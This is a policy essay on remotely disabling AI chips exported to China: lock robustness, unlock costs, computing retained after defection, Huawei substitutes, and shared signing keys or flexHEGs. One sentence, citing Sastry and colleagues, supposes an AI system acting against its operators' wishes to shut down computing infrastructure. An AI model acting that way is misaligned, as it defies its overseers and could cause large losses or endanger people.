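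A mining company whose customers could earn around $5 a day per card broke the limit after about 15 months, with a single piece of software that unlocked most of the affected models. An operating licence is easier to enforce because it does not have to single out one kind of computing, but a government would put far more effort into breaking it than the mining company did.

Machine tools provide a longer record. These computer-controlled machines cut metal parts precisely enough for missiles and nuclear weapons, and some Japanese models stop working if anyone moves them. Marubeni Citizen-Cincom fitted relocation detectors to some exports from 2001 (American Machinist, *Machine Tools as WMDs*). In December 2007 Yamazaki Mazak said it was fitting them to every new machine (American Machinist, *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance*, 2007). The Japanese builders'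 association warns that owners must contact the maker before moving such a machine (JMTBA, *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan*, 2024).

Two decades of use are weak evidence of these locks' strength, because makers do not seem to have published how often the locks stop a relocated machine or how often owners defeat them. DMG Mori (2024), a German-Japanese maker, said it was fitting more of them but could not rule out that third parties had delivered its machines illegally to Russia. C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024) traced Western and Asian machine tools that reached Russia through brokers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

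Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants and judged that 80 per cent had probably arrived before the invasion, according to the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch. A relocation lock would not stop those machines unless someone moved them. Location checks on AI chips likewise would not stop a lawful owner who breaks the agreement without moving the chips.

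A licensing system could build on confidential computing, a security feature that data-centre chips already have. It is meant to keep a customer's code and data secret even from the company running the machine, and Nvidia offers it on its GPUs. But Ansari notes that its designers generally don't aim to resist sophisticated physical attacks. He quotes RAND's 2024 report, which found that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, has acknowledged that an attacker can learn about protected data by measuring a processor's power use. Rohlf adds that these systems often have the same software flaws as ordinary programs.

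The most encouraging precedent is the Secure Enclave, the security processor in iPhones, which Rohlf agrees has largely held up in recent years. He expects an adversary to invest much more in unlocking AI chips than anyone has in unlocking iPhones. Apple also benefits from iPhone owners wanting its security updates, an advantage the seller of a locked AI chip would lose after defection.

### Would a delay be enough?

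A lock that held for only a year or two could still be useful, because by then the chips would be older and the forbidden training run would have been delayed. Ansari argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a highly capable state, but he gives no figures. The table shows how long 100 workstations running day and night would take to do this work. The times per chip are illustrative, and the longest comes from the security-block example.

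| Workstation time per chip | To unlock 20,000 chips | To unlock 360,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 days | 5 months |
| 10 hours | 12 weeks | 4 years |
| 83 hours | 1.9 years | 34 years |

A government could buy more equipment, and 1,000 workstations would cut each total to a tenth. It might also not need every chip. At 10 hours per chip, the original 100 workstations could finish 20,000 chips, or one month's deliveries in the scenario, in about 12 weeks.

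The cost would probably not deter such a state. At the server prices that mainland sellers were asking in November 2026, an H200 cost more than $110,000. Unlocking 360,000 chips at $10,000 each would cost $3.6 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of replacing them at that price.

Chips cut off from Nvidia would also lose firmware fixes, official repairs and replacements, but the effect might be slow. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, 1,600 chips would be lost each year, less than half a per cent of the stock. Chips that a laboratory had physically altered would presumably fail more often.

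Russia's weapons factories show how long an industry can manage without its suppliers' support. Western makers of machine tools announced their withdrawal in 2022. Steblivskyi and Liemienov's *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* reports that companies in the Almaz-Antey arms group have since been developing spare parts for the Western tools and planning to replace their control systems. In May 2026 a plant that once belonged to DMG Mori exhibited copies of Western machines fitted with Russian controllers. But Russian manufacturers still seemed to prefer controllers from Japan's Fanuc, which reach them inside Chinese-made machines. Replacing a machine tool's controller could also remove any lock it contains. The owner of an AI chip with Petrie's security blocks could not remove the lock this way, because the blocks are part of the circuits that do the computing.

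O'Gara and colleagues argue that short product lives limit the damage from a successful attack. If data centres replace their chips every two or three years and each generation fixes the last one's flaws, attackers have to start again. This helps a seller while sales continue. Once export relief is withdrawn, China would receive no new generation, and its laboratories could keep trying to break the locks on the chips they had.

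The delay also depends on when the work begins. A laboratory that had studied sample chips for 18 months might have its method ready on the day the licences stopped. There might then be almost no delay if the method used a firmware flaw, while a physical attack would take only as long as applying it to the chips.

### Trials that could settle it

The CNAS researchers recommended that the US government pay outsiders to attack chip security, starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the hardware protections on current AI chips. Petrie wanted reviewers with no ties to chipmakers, and suggested loosening export controls as a reward for companies if nobody found a serious flaw. O'Gara and colleagues note that existing tamper protections have had little testing on high-performance AI chips. They suggest that researchers could start with reprogrammable chips if chip designers won't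 cooperate.

For an agreement with China, a trial would have to measure the cost of the first successful attack separately from the cost of repeating it. Suppose finding a software flaw in one lock costs $500 million, after which unlocking each chip is free. Breaking another lock costs $5 million the first time and $5,000 for each chip after that. A trial that measured only the cost of the first success would make the second lock look 100 times weaker. But unlocking 360,000 chips would cost about $1.8 billion with the second lock, more than three times as much as with the first.

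The published results should also include how long the attack took per chip, the share of chips it destroyed, and how fast and reliably the surviving chips ran afterwards. To match the conditions after defection, contestants would need to own the chips, have about as long to study them as the agreement had lasted, and face no firmware updates once the trial began. Petrie's firmware lock could be tested first because it might run on existing chips, and the security blocks could be tested once someone had built them.

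A trial could give stronger evidence that a lock is weak than that it is strong. If a university team unlocked 1,000 chips for a few hundred dollars each, nobody could rely on that lock against China. Even if every team failed, a government might succeed with more money and better equipment, and a government that already had a working method would have good reason not to enter the trial.

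## Would switching the chips off hurt enough, and soon enough?

Even if outside teams attacked the lock for 18 months and failed to break it, the United States would still need to know how much China would lose when the licences ran out, and how quickly. The lock would be a weak threat if China could finish the forbidden training before the chips stopped, or replace the chips within a few months.

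### What the seller cannot take back

As with rented chips, a cut-off takes away future computing but leaves the buyer everything the chips have already produced. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, which its owner can copy to any machine with enough memory. DeepSeek serves its V4.1 Flash model to large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with software that also supports Nvidia's, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. If China finished training the forbidden model on H200s before the cut-off, it could still run the model on Chinese chips.

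It could probably improve the model on Huawei's chips too. After the main training run, developers refine a model by having it generate many answers and scoring them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, points out that this mostly means running a finished model, the work at which Huawei's chips are closest to Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips could carry DeepSeek's current user traffic and much of this refinement.

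The buyer's engineers would also keep what they had learned about running thousands of chips together and about which model designs work. Only software written specifically for Nvidia's chips would lose much of its value.

### How much computing the buyer keeps

A simple model with round, illustrative numbers shows what the lock could recover, measured in chip-days (one chip running for one day). In it, China holds 500,000 H200-class chips, each with three years (1,095 days) of use left, when it breaks the agreement. The United States takes 30 days to detect this and decide to stop renewing licences. Licences last 90 days and renewal dates are evenly spread, so the average chip then has 45 days left on its licence.

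- With no lock, China keeps 500,000 × 1,095 = 547.5 million chip-days.
- With a lock that holds, each chip runs for another 75 days on average, so China keeps 37.5 million chip-days, or about 7 per cent.
- If China frees 10 per cent of the chips from the lock, those 50,000 chips provide 54.75 million chip-days and the rest provide 33.75 million. The total is 88.5 million, or about 16 per cent.

If the buyer frees a share *f* of the chips, the seller takes *d* days to act, and each licence lasts *L* days, then the share of computing that the buyer keeps is *f* + (1 − *f*) × (*d* + *L*/2) / 1,095.

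| Time to detect and decide | Licence term | Kept if no chips are freed | Kept if 10% are freed | Kept if half are freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 days | 3% | 13% | 52% |
| 30 days | 90 days | 7% | 16% | 53% |
| 30 days | 1 year | 19% | 27% | 60% |
| 180 days | 7 days | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| 180 days | 90 days | 21% | 28% | 60% |

Short licences help little if Washington hesitates. With a 180-day delay, cutting the term from 90 days to a week only reduces what China keeps from 21 to 17 per cent. Unlocking chips makes more difference. Every 1 per cent of the chips that China unlocks gives it another 5.1 million chip-days, about what the whole stock produces in ten days, so unlocking 10 per cent is worth as much to China as another 102 days of delay.

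The model assumes that owners have no spare licences. One spare for each chip would raise the 7 per cent to 15 per cent. The model also assumes that China frees its chips on the first day, which overstates what China keeps if freeing them takes months.

### A few weeks may be enough

Even 7 per cent is a lot of computing. Cunningham estimated that 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s would in theory need about five days, or 250,000 chip-days, to complete a main training run the size of the one for Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Even if it took four H200s to match one GB300, the run would need only 1 million H200 chip-days. A cluster of 50,000 H200s would finish it in 20 days, before the United States had decided what to do.

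An agreement would probably set its limit above what Chinese companies had already trained. On the same assumptions, a run ten times larger would need 10 million chip-days. That would take 200 days on 50,000 H200s, so the licences would expire before the run finished. On 200,000 H200s it would take 50 days, and about 390,000 chips would still have valid licences on day 50.

Linking 200,000 chips for a single run is difficult, because they have to exchange data constantly and one failed machine can hold up thousands of others. A limit on cluster size, like RAND's "fixed set", could therefore make expiring licences more useful by making a forbidden run take longer, so that the licences could expire before it finished.

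China could also do most of the preparation before breaking the agreement. According to Cunningham, the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a new model. The rest goes to experiments, smaller trial versions and later refinement. Much of that work could stay under the agreement's limit, so only the final run would remain after China broke it.

If every chip renewed its licence on the same day, China could choose to defect the next morning, turning the inspectors away with 89 days left on every licence. Spreading the renewal dates evenly prevents this. The seller could shorten the delay further by making each renewal depend on a recent inspection. If the licences stopped as soon as inspectors were refused entry, China would keep about 4 per cent instead of 7, though a mistaken report could then stop an honest owner's chips.

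Early computing is also worth more than late computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months, so a given chip matters less as time passes. If the value of a chip-day halved every nine months, the computing China kept would be worth about 18 per cent of the total value, rather than 7 per cent.

### Could Chinese chips replace them?

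After the licences ran out, China would need other chips to replace the ones it lost. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined arithmetic speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Measured by arithmetic speed alone, replacing 500,000 H200s would take nearly seven months of Huawei's entire output, which Chinese companies already want for other work. Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, which will equal about 23 million H100s.

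Huawei cannot quickly make more chips because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies a processor with data. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

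Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 572,000, of about 2 million in total, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more chips than they had a year earlier. These figures count chips regardless of how powerful they are, so they overstate how close the Chinese makers are to Nvidia.

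China also has a large stock of chips without locks. Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate implies that the country had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. If China added 500,000 locked H200s to that stock, switching them off would remove about a fifth of the combined total.

A larger sale would make the threat of a cut-off stronger. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) warned that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. If all the chips had locks, a cut-off would remove about 60 per cent of China's enlarged stock. But by the same model, China would keep 225 million chip-days after defecting, six times as many as with 500,000 chips.

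### How well Huawei's chips do the same work

The loss would be easier to make up in inference than in training. According to DeepSeek's own figures, reported in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, an Ascend 950 earns about 37 per cent as much per hour as an unnamed rival chip doing the same inference work, so about 2.7 Ascends would replace one rival chip. Users would notice little difference, since the typical wait for a reply to begin was 277 milliseconds on the Ascend and 205 on the rival.

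Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as an Ascend. A training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950s (range 33 to 146), compared with five days on the same number of GB300s. An H200's lead over the Ascend would be smaller, so losing the H200s might delay a large training run by weeks or months, depending on how many Ascends China could spare for it.

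Chinese companies have already trained large models without Nvidia. Meituan, a delivery company, reported that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham found the account technically plausible but noted that the model performs below the leading ones. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Huawei said its chips later did part of the training of V4-Flash, a lighter DeepSeek model (Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*).

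The November 2026 restrictions on renting chips abroad give a rough idea of what a sudden loss would do. Rented foreign chips had provided nearly a quarter of China's computing power, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are likely to fare worse, because they are unprofitable and need new models to keep raising money. Large companies can fall back on stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

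Switching off the H200s would remove a fifth of China's computing power, which is a similar loss, so it would probably hurt as well. But it might not hurt the forbidden project, because the Chinese government could move its remaining chips to that project and leave private companies with the shortage.

### Reserves and dependence

A buyer can use Chinese chips while holding them in reserve against a cut-off, because Huawei's Ascends can serve customers until then and switch to training afterwards. In April 2026, while a dispute between Washington and Beijing held up H200 deliveries, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba rushed to order the Ascend 950, although the version then on sale was weaker than the H200 (The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026)).

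Such orders would weaken the threat over the life of an agreement, because they would pay for better Chinese chips. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. The strongest Ascend 950 does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, so the Ascend 960, due in 2027, should match the H200 on paper. The seller would then have to offer newer chips to maintain the same leverage, and those would leave China with more computing power if it defected.

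Software has the opposite effect. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a program to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, takes a lot of work. Epoch AI expects CANN to improve as Chinese developers use it and report its faults to Huawei. If relief let those developers go back to Nvidia, Huawei would lose some of that feedback, and a later cut-off would hurt more. Beijing could limit dependence on Nvidia by rationing American chips, as it has with the H200.

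DeepSeek is trying to make it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. In September 2026 it released programming tools for Huawei's Ascend 950 that work much like its tools for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek described the aim as "independent, self-controlled GPU software ecosystems" (Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026)). Few developers seemed interested at first. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 515 users had bookmarked one of the Huawei tools, against 8,522 for its Nvidia counterpart (TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* (2026)). The tools also need Ascend 950 chips, which few developers have. But a handful of large companies do most of China's advanced training, so a cut-off would lose much of its force if they alone could switch.

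### Stopping, slowing or withholding

Even without a lock, the United States could respond to a breach by ending deliveries. Suppose the agreement promised China another 20,000 H200s a month for three years, and the United States stopped them 30 days after the breach. In the first 120 days China would lose about 2.7 million chip-days, compared with 22.5 million under the lock in the model. Over three years the losses would be proportionally closer, at 373 million and 510 million. No laboratory could undo the withholding, and China would lose more if the promised chips were newer than the H200. But the loss would come too late to stop a training run already under way, and it would be small if Beijing had already decided to stop importing chips.

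A complete shutdown would act sooner than a slowdown, but leaders might hesitate to order one because it would also cut off hospitals and businesses. They might agree to slow the chips much earlier. If both measures took effect as the 90-day licences ran out, an 80 per cent slowdown ordered on day 10 would take 18 million chip-days from China in the first 100 days, while a complete stop ordered on day 100 would take none. Over three years the stop would take more, leaving China with 13 per cent of its computing, compared with 24 per cent under the slowdown.

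The seller could also refuse renewals for only some of the chips, since each licence names one chip. Petrie's firmware design can only turn a chip on or off, though he expected that a later update could add finer controls. Stopping 80 per cent of the chips would leave the same total computing power as slowing all of them by 80 per cent. But 100,000 chips at full speed would be much more useful for a large training run than 500,000 slow ones, because the owner would have to link all the slow ones together.

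The United States could use these responses in stages. It could halt deliveries on the day inspectors were turned away, slow the installed chips as their licences expired, and stop them completely if China did not let the inspectors back in. China would lose less at each stage than in an immediate shutdown, and it could avoid further losses by returning to the agreement. But it would also have more time to finish the forbidden run.

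## Who would hold the keys, and could either side trust them?

Whether the United States slows the chips or stops them, someone has to decide that China has broken the agreement and refuse to sign new licences. Reversible relief therefore depends on the seller's threat to stop the chips if the buyer breaks the agreement and on its assurance that they will keep running otherwise. A buyer that doubts either has less reason to comply. If it doubts the assurance, it also has less reason to accept the chips in the first place, because they might stop even if it complies.

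If the US government alone held the signing key, its threat would be strong and its assurance weak, because nobody else could block it. Suppose China has kept every commitment for a year in the earlier scenario, and the two governments then fall out over tariffs. Washington could threaten to let the licences lapse on 240,000 chips that Chinese companies have already paid for. In a war over Taiwan it would have a much stronger motive to do so, and Beijing would hardly believe a promise to keep renewing them. American law would give China little protection, since BIS can revoke export licences without notice and could presumably withhold operating licences as freely if it made them a condition of sale.

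Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, because many states would not accept one government having that much leverage over them.

Outsiders might also abuse the mechanism. Sastry and colleagues warned that remote enforcement could create serious security and privacy risks. Criminals, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, might use it to shut down computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses or even endangering people. The researchers thought such mechanisms might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high. Two governments that had agreed to limit AI training might well believe it was, but a government that wanted a lock only to protect a commercial lead would not meet that test.

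### Would the seller ever use it?

Washington might also hesitate to carry out the threat. Stopping the chips would probably end Nvidia's sales to China and alarm its customers elsewhere. The US government would lose its 25 per cent charge on H200s, and Beijing could retaliate against American companies. If Beijing expected Washington to hesitate, it could start with small breaches, each too minor to justify a shutdown.

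Expiring licences should make hesitation less of a problem, because the chips stop working if officials do nothing. But 360,000 chips on 90-day licences need 4,000 new licences a day, so the issuer would almost certainly automate renewals, and someone would then have to intervene to stop the renewals.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, modelled when a country would gain by being the first to break an AI agreement. They set the value of a lasting agreement at 1. If either side breaks it, both race to develop AI, and the race ends either in a catastrophe for both or in a victory for one. Catastrophe and defeat are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement pays if

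*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* > 1,

where *W* is the value of winning, *c* is the chance of catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the side that moves first wins the race if there is no catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a country gains by moving first only if *p* is above 74 per cent.

Their model treats the two sides as equals, but a lock that only one side controls would give that side an advantage. Suppose that without a lock, each side would have a 65 per cent chance of winning if it broke the agreement first, which is too low for either to gain by doing so. A lock on China's chips might cut China's chance to 55 per cent and raise the US chance to 80 per cent, since Washington could stop China's chips as it left the agreement. Breaking the agreement would then be worth 0.74 to China and 1.08 to the United States, so the lock would give Washington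 a reason to break an agreement it would otherwise have kept. These figures are illustrative, and a lock on only a fifth of China's computing power would probably change the odds by less.

### The F-35 dispute

Even close allies worry about a supplier's control over what they have bought. In March 2025, the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and European newspapers began asking whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35, an American stealth fighter that several NATO countries fly. Fortune (2025) reported that Portugal and Canada were reviewing their plans to buy the jet. A later Fortune (2025) article linked the possible loss of orders to President Trump's trade war.

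On 18 March the Pentagon office that manages the F-35 programme said "there is no kill switch", in a denial that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, carried on its website as *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. The Swiss defence ministry and Belgium's military chief had already rejected the rumour.

In *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, Trevithick and Rogoway (2025) found no evidence of a kill switch but argued that the United States did not need one. Owners must send many sealed electronic parts to designated facilities for repair. They plan missions through an American-controlled computer network, and the data files that help the jet avoid enemy air defences come from facilities in the United States. Without this support, a fleet would quickly lose much of its capability and then stop flying.

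Washington has also shown that it will cut off an ally. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, even though Turkish companies were major suppliers of parts for the jet. Turkey could not collect aircraft it had already paid for. This suggests that the United States would carry out a threat even when doing so hurts its own interests, but withholding undelivered jets is easier than disabling ones in service.

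Israel is the only buyer that has negotiated the right to operate its F-35s outside the American network, using its own software and doing its own major maintenance. Others have considered acting without permission. In February 2026 a Dutch defence minister, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that an owner could "jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", according to Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears*. He gave no sign that anyone had tried. He also said that the F-35 was still better than other fighters, and a Chinese company might accept a locked Blackwell chip for the same reason, if it was better than the alternatives.

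The Pentagon's denial could not settle the matter because the jets depend on American support whether or not they contain a switch. A data-centre chip depends on its maker much less after delivery, so a lock would create a dependence that Chinese buyers don't have now, and it would be on a rival rather than an ally.

### Who could sign the licences

Washington could make its assurance more believable by giving up sole control of the signing key. Nvidia could hold it instead, since it already signs the chips' firmware. But Petrie warned that fear of bad publicity might keep a chipmaker from refusing licences. Beijing would also gain little protection, since the US government could order Nvidia to stop signing.

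A neutral body would have no stake in tariffs or chip sales, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that it would be hard to find or create an institution that all the major powers trusted with such authority. The body's staff and bank accounts would have to be in some country, whose government could pressure them. It would also need evidence of a breach, and in the scenario China has just turned the inspectors away.

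Petrie suggested that each licence might need signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. He proposed this mainly as protection against a stolen key, but it would also limit what any one government could do. Under a two-thirds rule with nine regulators, six would have to sign, so any four could stop the chips by refusing. The result would depend on who the nine were. If four usually sided with Washington, it could still stop the chips over tariffs, and if six usually sided with Beijing, the chips would keep running after a breach.

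Aarne and Petrie also consider letting any one of several major states sign licences, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. That would protect a small country from a single powerful one. It would not work in an agreement with China, which would be one of those states and could renew its own licences.

Sastry and colleagues compared shared control over large training runs to the locks on nuclear weapons, which take more than one authorised person to release. They noted that sharing control makes it harder for one party to act alone but gives great power to anyone with a veto. The people who release nuclear weapons normally answer to the same government, whereas the signers of chip licences would include rivals. The signers would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and its owner might want to keep those details secret.

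### Three holders, any two of whom can decide

Suppose the United States, China and a neutral body each hold a key, and a licence is valid with any two signatures. China would always sign for its own chips, so they would keep running as long as either the United States or the neutral body also signed. The United States could not shut them down by itself in a tariff dispute, and after a breach it would have to persuade the neutral body to stop signing. If the neutral body kept signing during a 90-day inquiry, China would still get about 8 per cent of the chips' remaining three years of computing.

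The holders could instead agree that chips run until they receive a stop order signed by any two holders. If all three holders take a side, the majority gets its way under both rules, at least on paper. The results differ when a holder does nothing or China blocks the order.

| Situation | Any two must sign to renew | Any two must sign to stop |
|---|---|---|
| China breaks the agreement, and the neutral body agrees that it has | Chips stop as their licences run out | The order is valid, but China can keep it from reaching the chips |
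| Washington wants to stop the chips over tariffs, and the neutral body objects | China and the neutral body renew the licences | Chips keep running because Washington has only one signature |
| The neutral body shuts down, and the other two disagree | Chips stop, because China's signature is not enough | Chips keep running, because Washington's signature is not enough |
| All three stop cooperating | Chips stop as their licences run out | Chips keep running indefinitely |

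If the neutral body shut down, Washington alone could stop the chips under the renewal rule, while Beijing could keep them running under the stop-order rule. Each government might therefore benefit from paralysing the neutral body, for instance by cutting its funding. This danger would be smaller if the United States, China and three neutral bodies each held a key and any three signatures renewed a licence. One neutral body could then fail without giving either government control, because China could still renew its licences with the signatures of the other two.

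The holders could try to combine the two rules by having a computer renew every licence automatically unless two of them objected. Chips would still stop if China cut off their communications, but they would keep running if a holder stayed silent. However, whoever ran the computer could stop the chips by switching it off.

Replacing a holder would be difficult because nobody can change the public keys built into Petrie's security blocks. The holders could pass their secret keys to successors but could not prove that they had kept no copies. If they lost every key, the chips would stop working permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

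### Rules enforced on the chip

Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) to make agreements depend less on anyone's discretion. The separate processor in the chip's sealed enclosure, which they call a guarantee processor, would check everything that goes in or out. To enforce a limit on training, it would work as follows:

1. It counts the operations that the AI chip performs for a training run and signs a record of them.
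2. When chips exchange partial results, their guarantee processors also exchange these records, so dividing a run among thousands of chips does not hide its size.
3. If the next step would take the total over the agreed limit, the guarantee processor blocks it.
4. An outsider can ask for proof that a finished model stayed under the limit, without learning how its developer designed it.

In the scenario, the chips would block the forbidden training run and continue their other work, so nobody would have to decide whether China had broken the training limit. If the chips also needed no operating licence, Washington could not shut them off in a dispute over tariffs.

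On-chip rules would not cover the whole agreement. A chip cannot detect that China has turned inspectors away, and the rules do not apply to Huawei's processors or to Nvidia chips already in China. A developer might also train several smaller models and combine them into one system, although Petrie and colleagues expect this to perform worse than a single large model.

The rules would need updating as AI changed, so someone would still have to hold keys. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a few major states or blocs approve each update unanimously and that each update expire after, say, three months. If talks on the next update failed, every chip would lock, so any approver could demand concessions. They therefore consider letting a single approver extend the existing rules. But China could then agree to a stricter limit and secretly extend the old limit for some of its data centres. Requiring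 a majority would prevent that, but if there were three approvers, any two could make demands of the third.

A chip whose rules had expired could instead fall back on Petrie and colleagues' baseline ruleset. It might still work in small clusters or run finished models that the approvers had already judged safe. Hospitals and online services could keep running, and Washington could take away at most large-scale development, so its assurance would matter less to Beijing. Aarne and Petrie warn that the first flexHEGs would probably lack this feature because it is hard to build. Mistakes in it would also be hard to correct, since nobody could force an owner to install a new version.

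China might ask for the same controls on American chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power. That would answer Beijing's complaint about discrimination and reduce Washington's advantage from breaking the agreement first. However, American companies would then need China's consent to keep their data centres running, which Congress would be unlikely to accept. Both countries would also have an incentive to cheat secretly, because one that had learned to unlock its own chips could gain a lead while its rival's chips were still subject to the controls.

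### Letting both sides check the lock

Chinese buyers would need to know that a lock does only what the seller has disclosed, and American officials would need to know that it works. Publishing the firmware would help with both, because experts from each country could read the code and attestation would show whether a chip was running the published version. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for security chips, could be starting points for a guarantee processor. Publication would also help Chinese laboratories look for flaws, but a state could probably extract the firmware anyway.

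Published code does not reveal hidden circuits, so Aarne and Petrie propose joint inspection of the factories. Representatives of each bloc would watch production, and specialists would test perhaps one device in 1,000, chosen at random, and photograph its circuits in detail. For a monthly delivery of 20,000 chips, they would test about 20. If someone had altered 1,000 of the 20,000, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one altered device. The chance would be 95 per cent with 3,000 altered devices, but only about 10 per cent with 100. Sampling is therefore better at finding a switch hidden in most of the chips than at finding a few chips without a working lock.

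Inspections would be politically awkward because TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Taiwan's government might not want Chinese officials in those factories.

If the two sides could not agree on one trusted design, each could build its own guarantee processor, and every chip would contain both. The chip would lock if their outputs differed, so a secret bypass in one processor would fail because the other's output would not match. But either country could hide a fault in its own processor that made the outputs differ and locked the chip. Two processors would therefore do more to protect the American threat to disable the chips than to assure China that licensed chips would keep working.

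### What exists so far

Some of the parts exist, including the H100's security features and cryptographic methods for requiring several signatures. Data-centre inspections need no new technology, and Ansari rates them as ready to use.

FlexHEGs are still a proposal, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them "conceptual hardware modules". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled who should sign and what happens when a signer does not respond.

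American officials might also hesitate to rely on such a system. O'Gara and colleagues expect that governments might need "extremely high" confidence in hardware controls before rolling back export restrictions, and would probably still want other safeguards.

The United States, China and a neutral body could test the signing arrangement before anyone builds a flexHEG, because it is mostly software and procedure. They could issue practice licences to a few hundred test machines that enforce them in ordinary software, then rehearse a disputed breach, a lost key and a key holder that stops answering. The test would show how quickly the key holders reach a decision and whether honest owners lose the use of their machines in the meantime, but not whether a lock resists attack.
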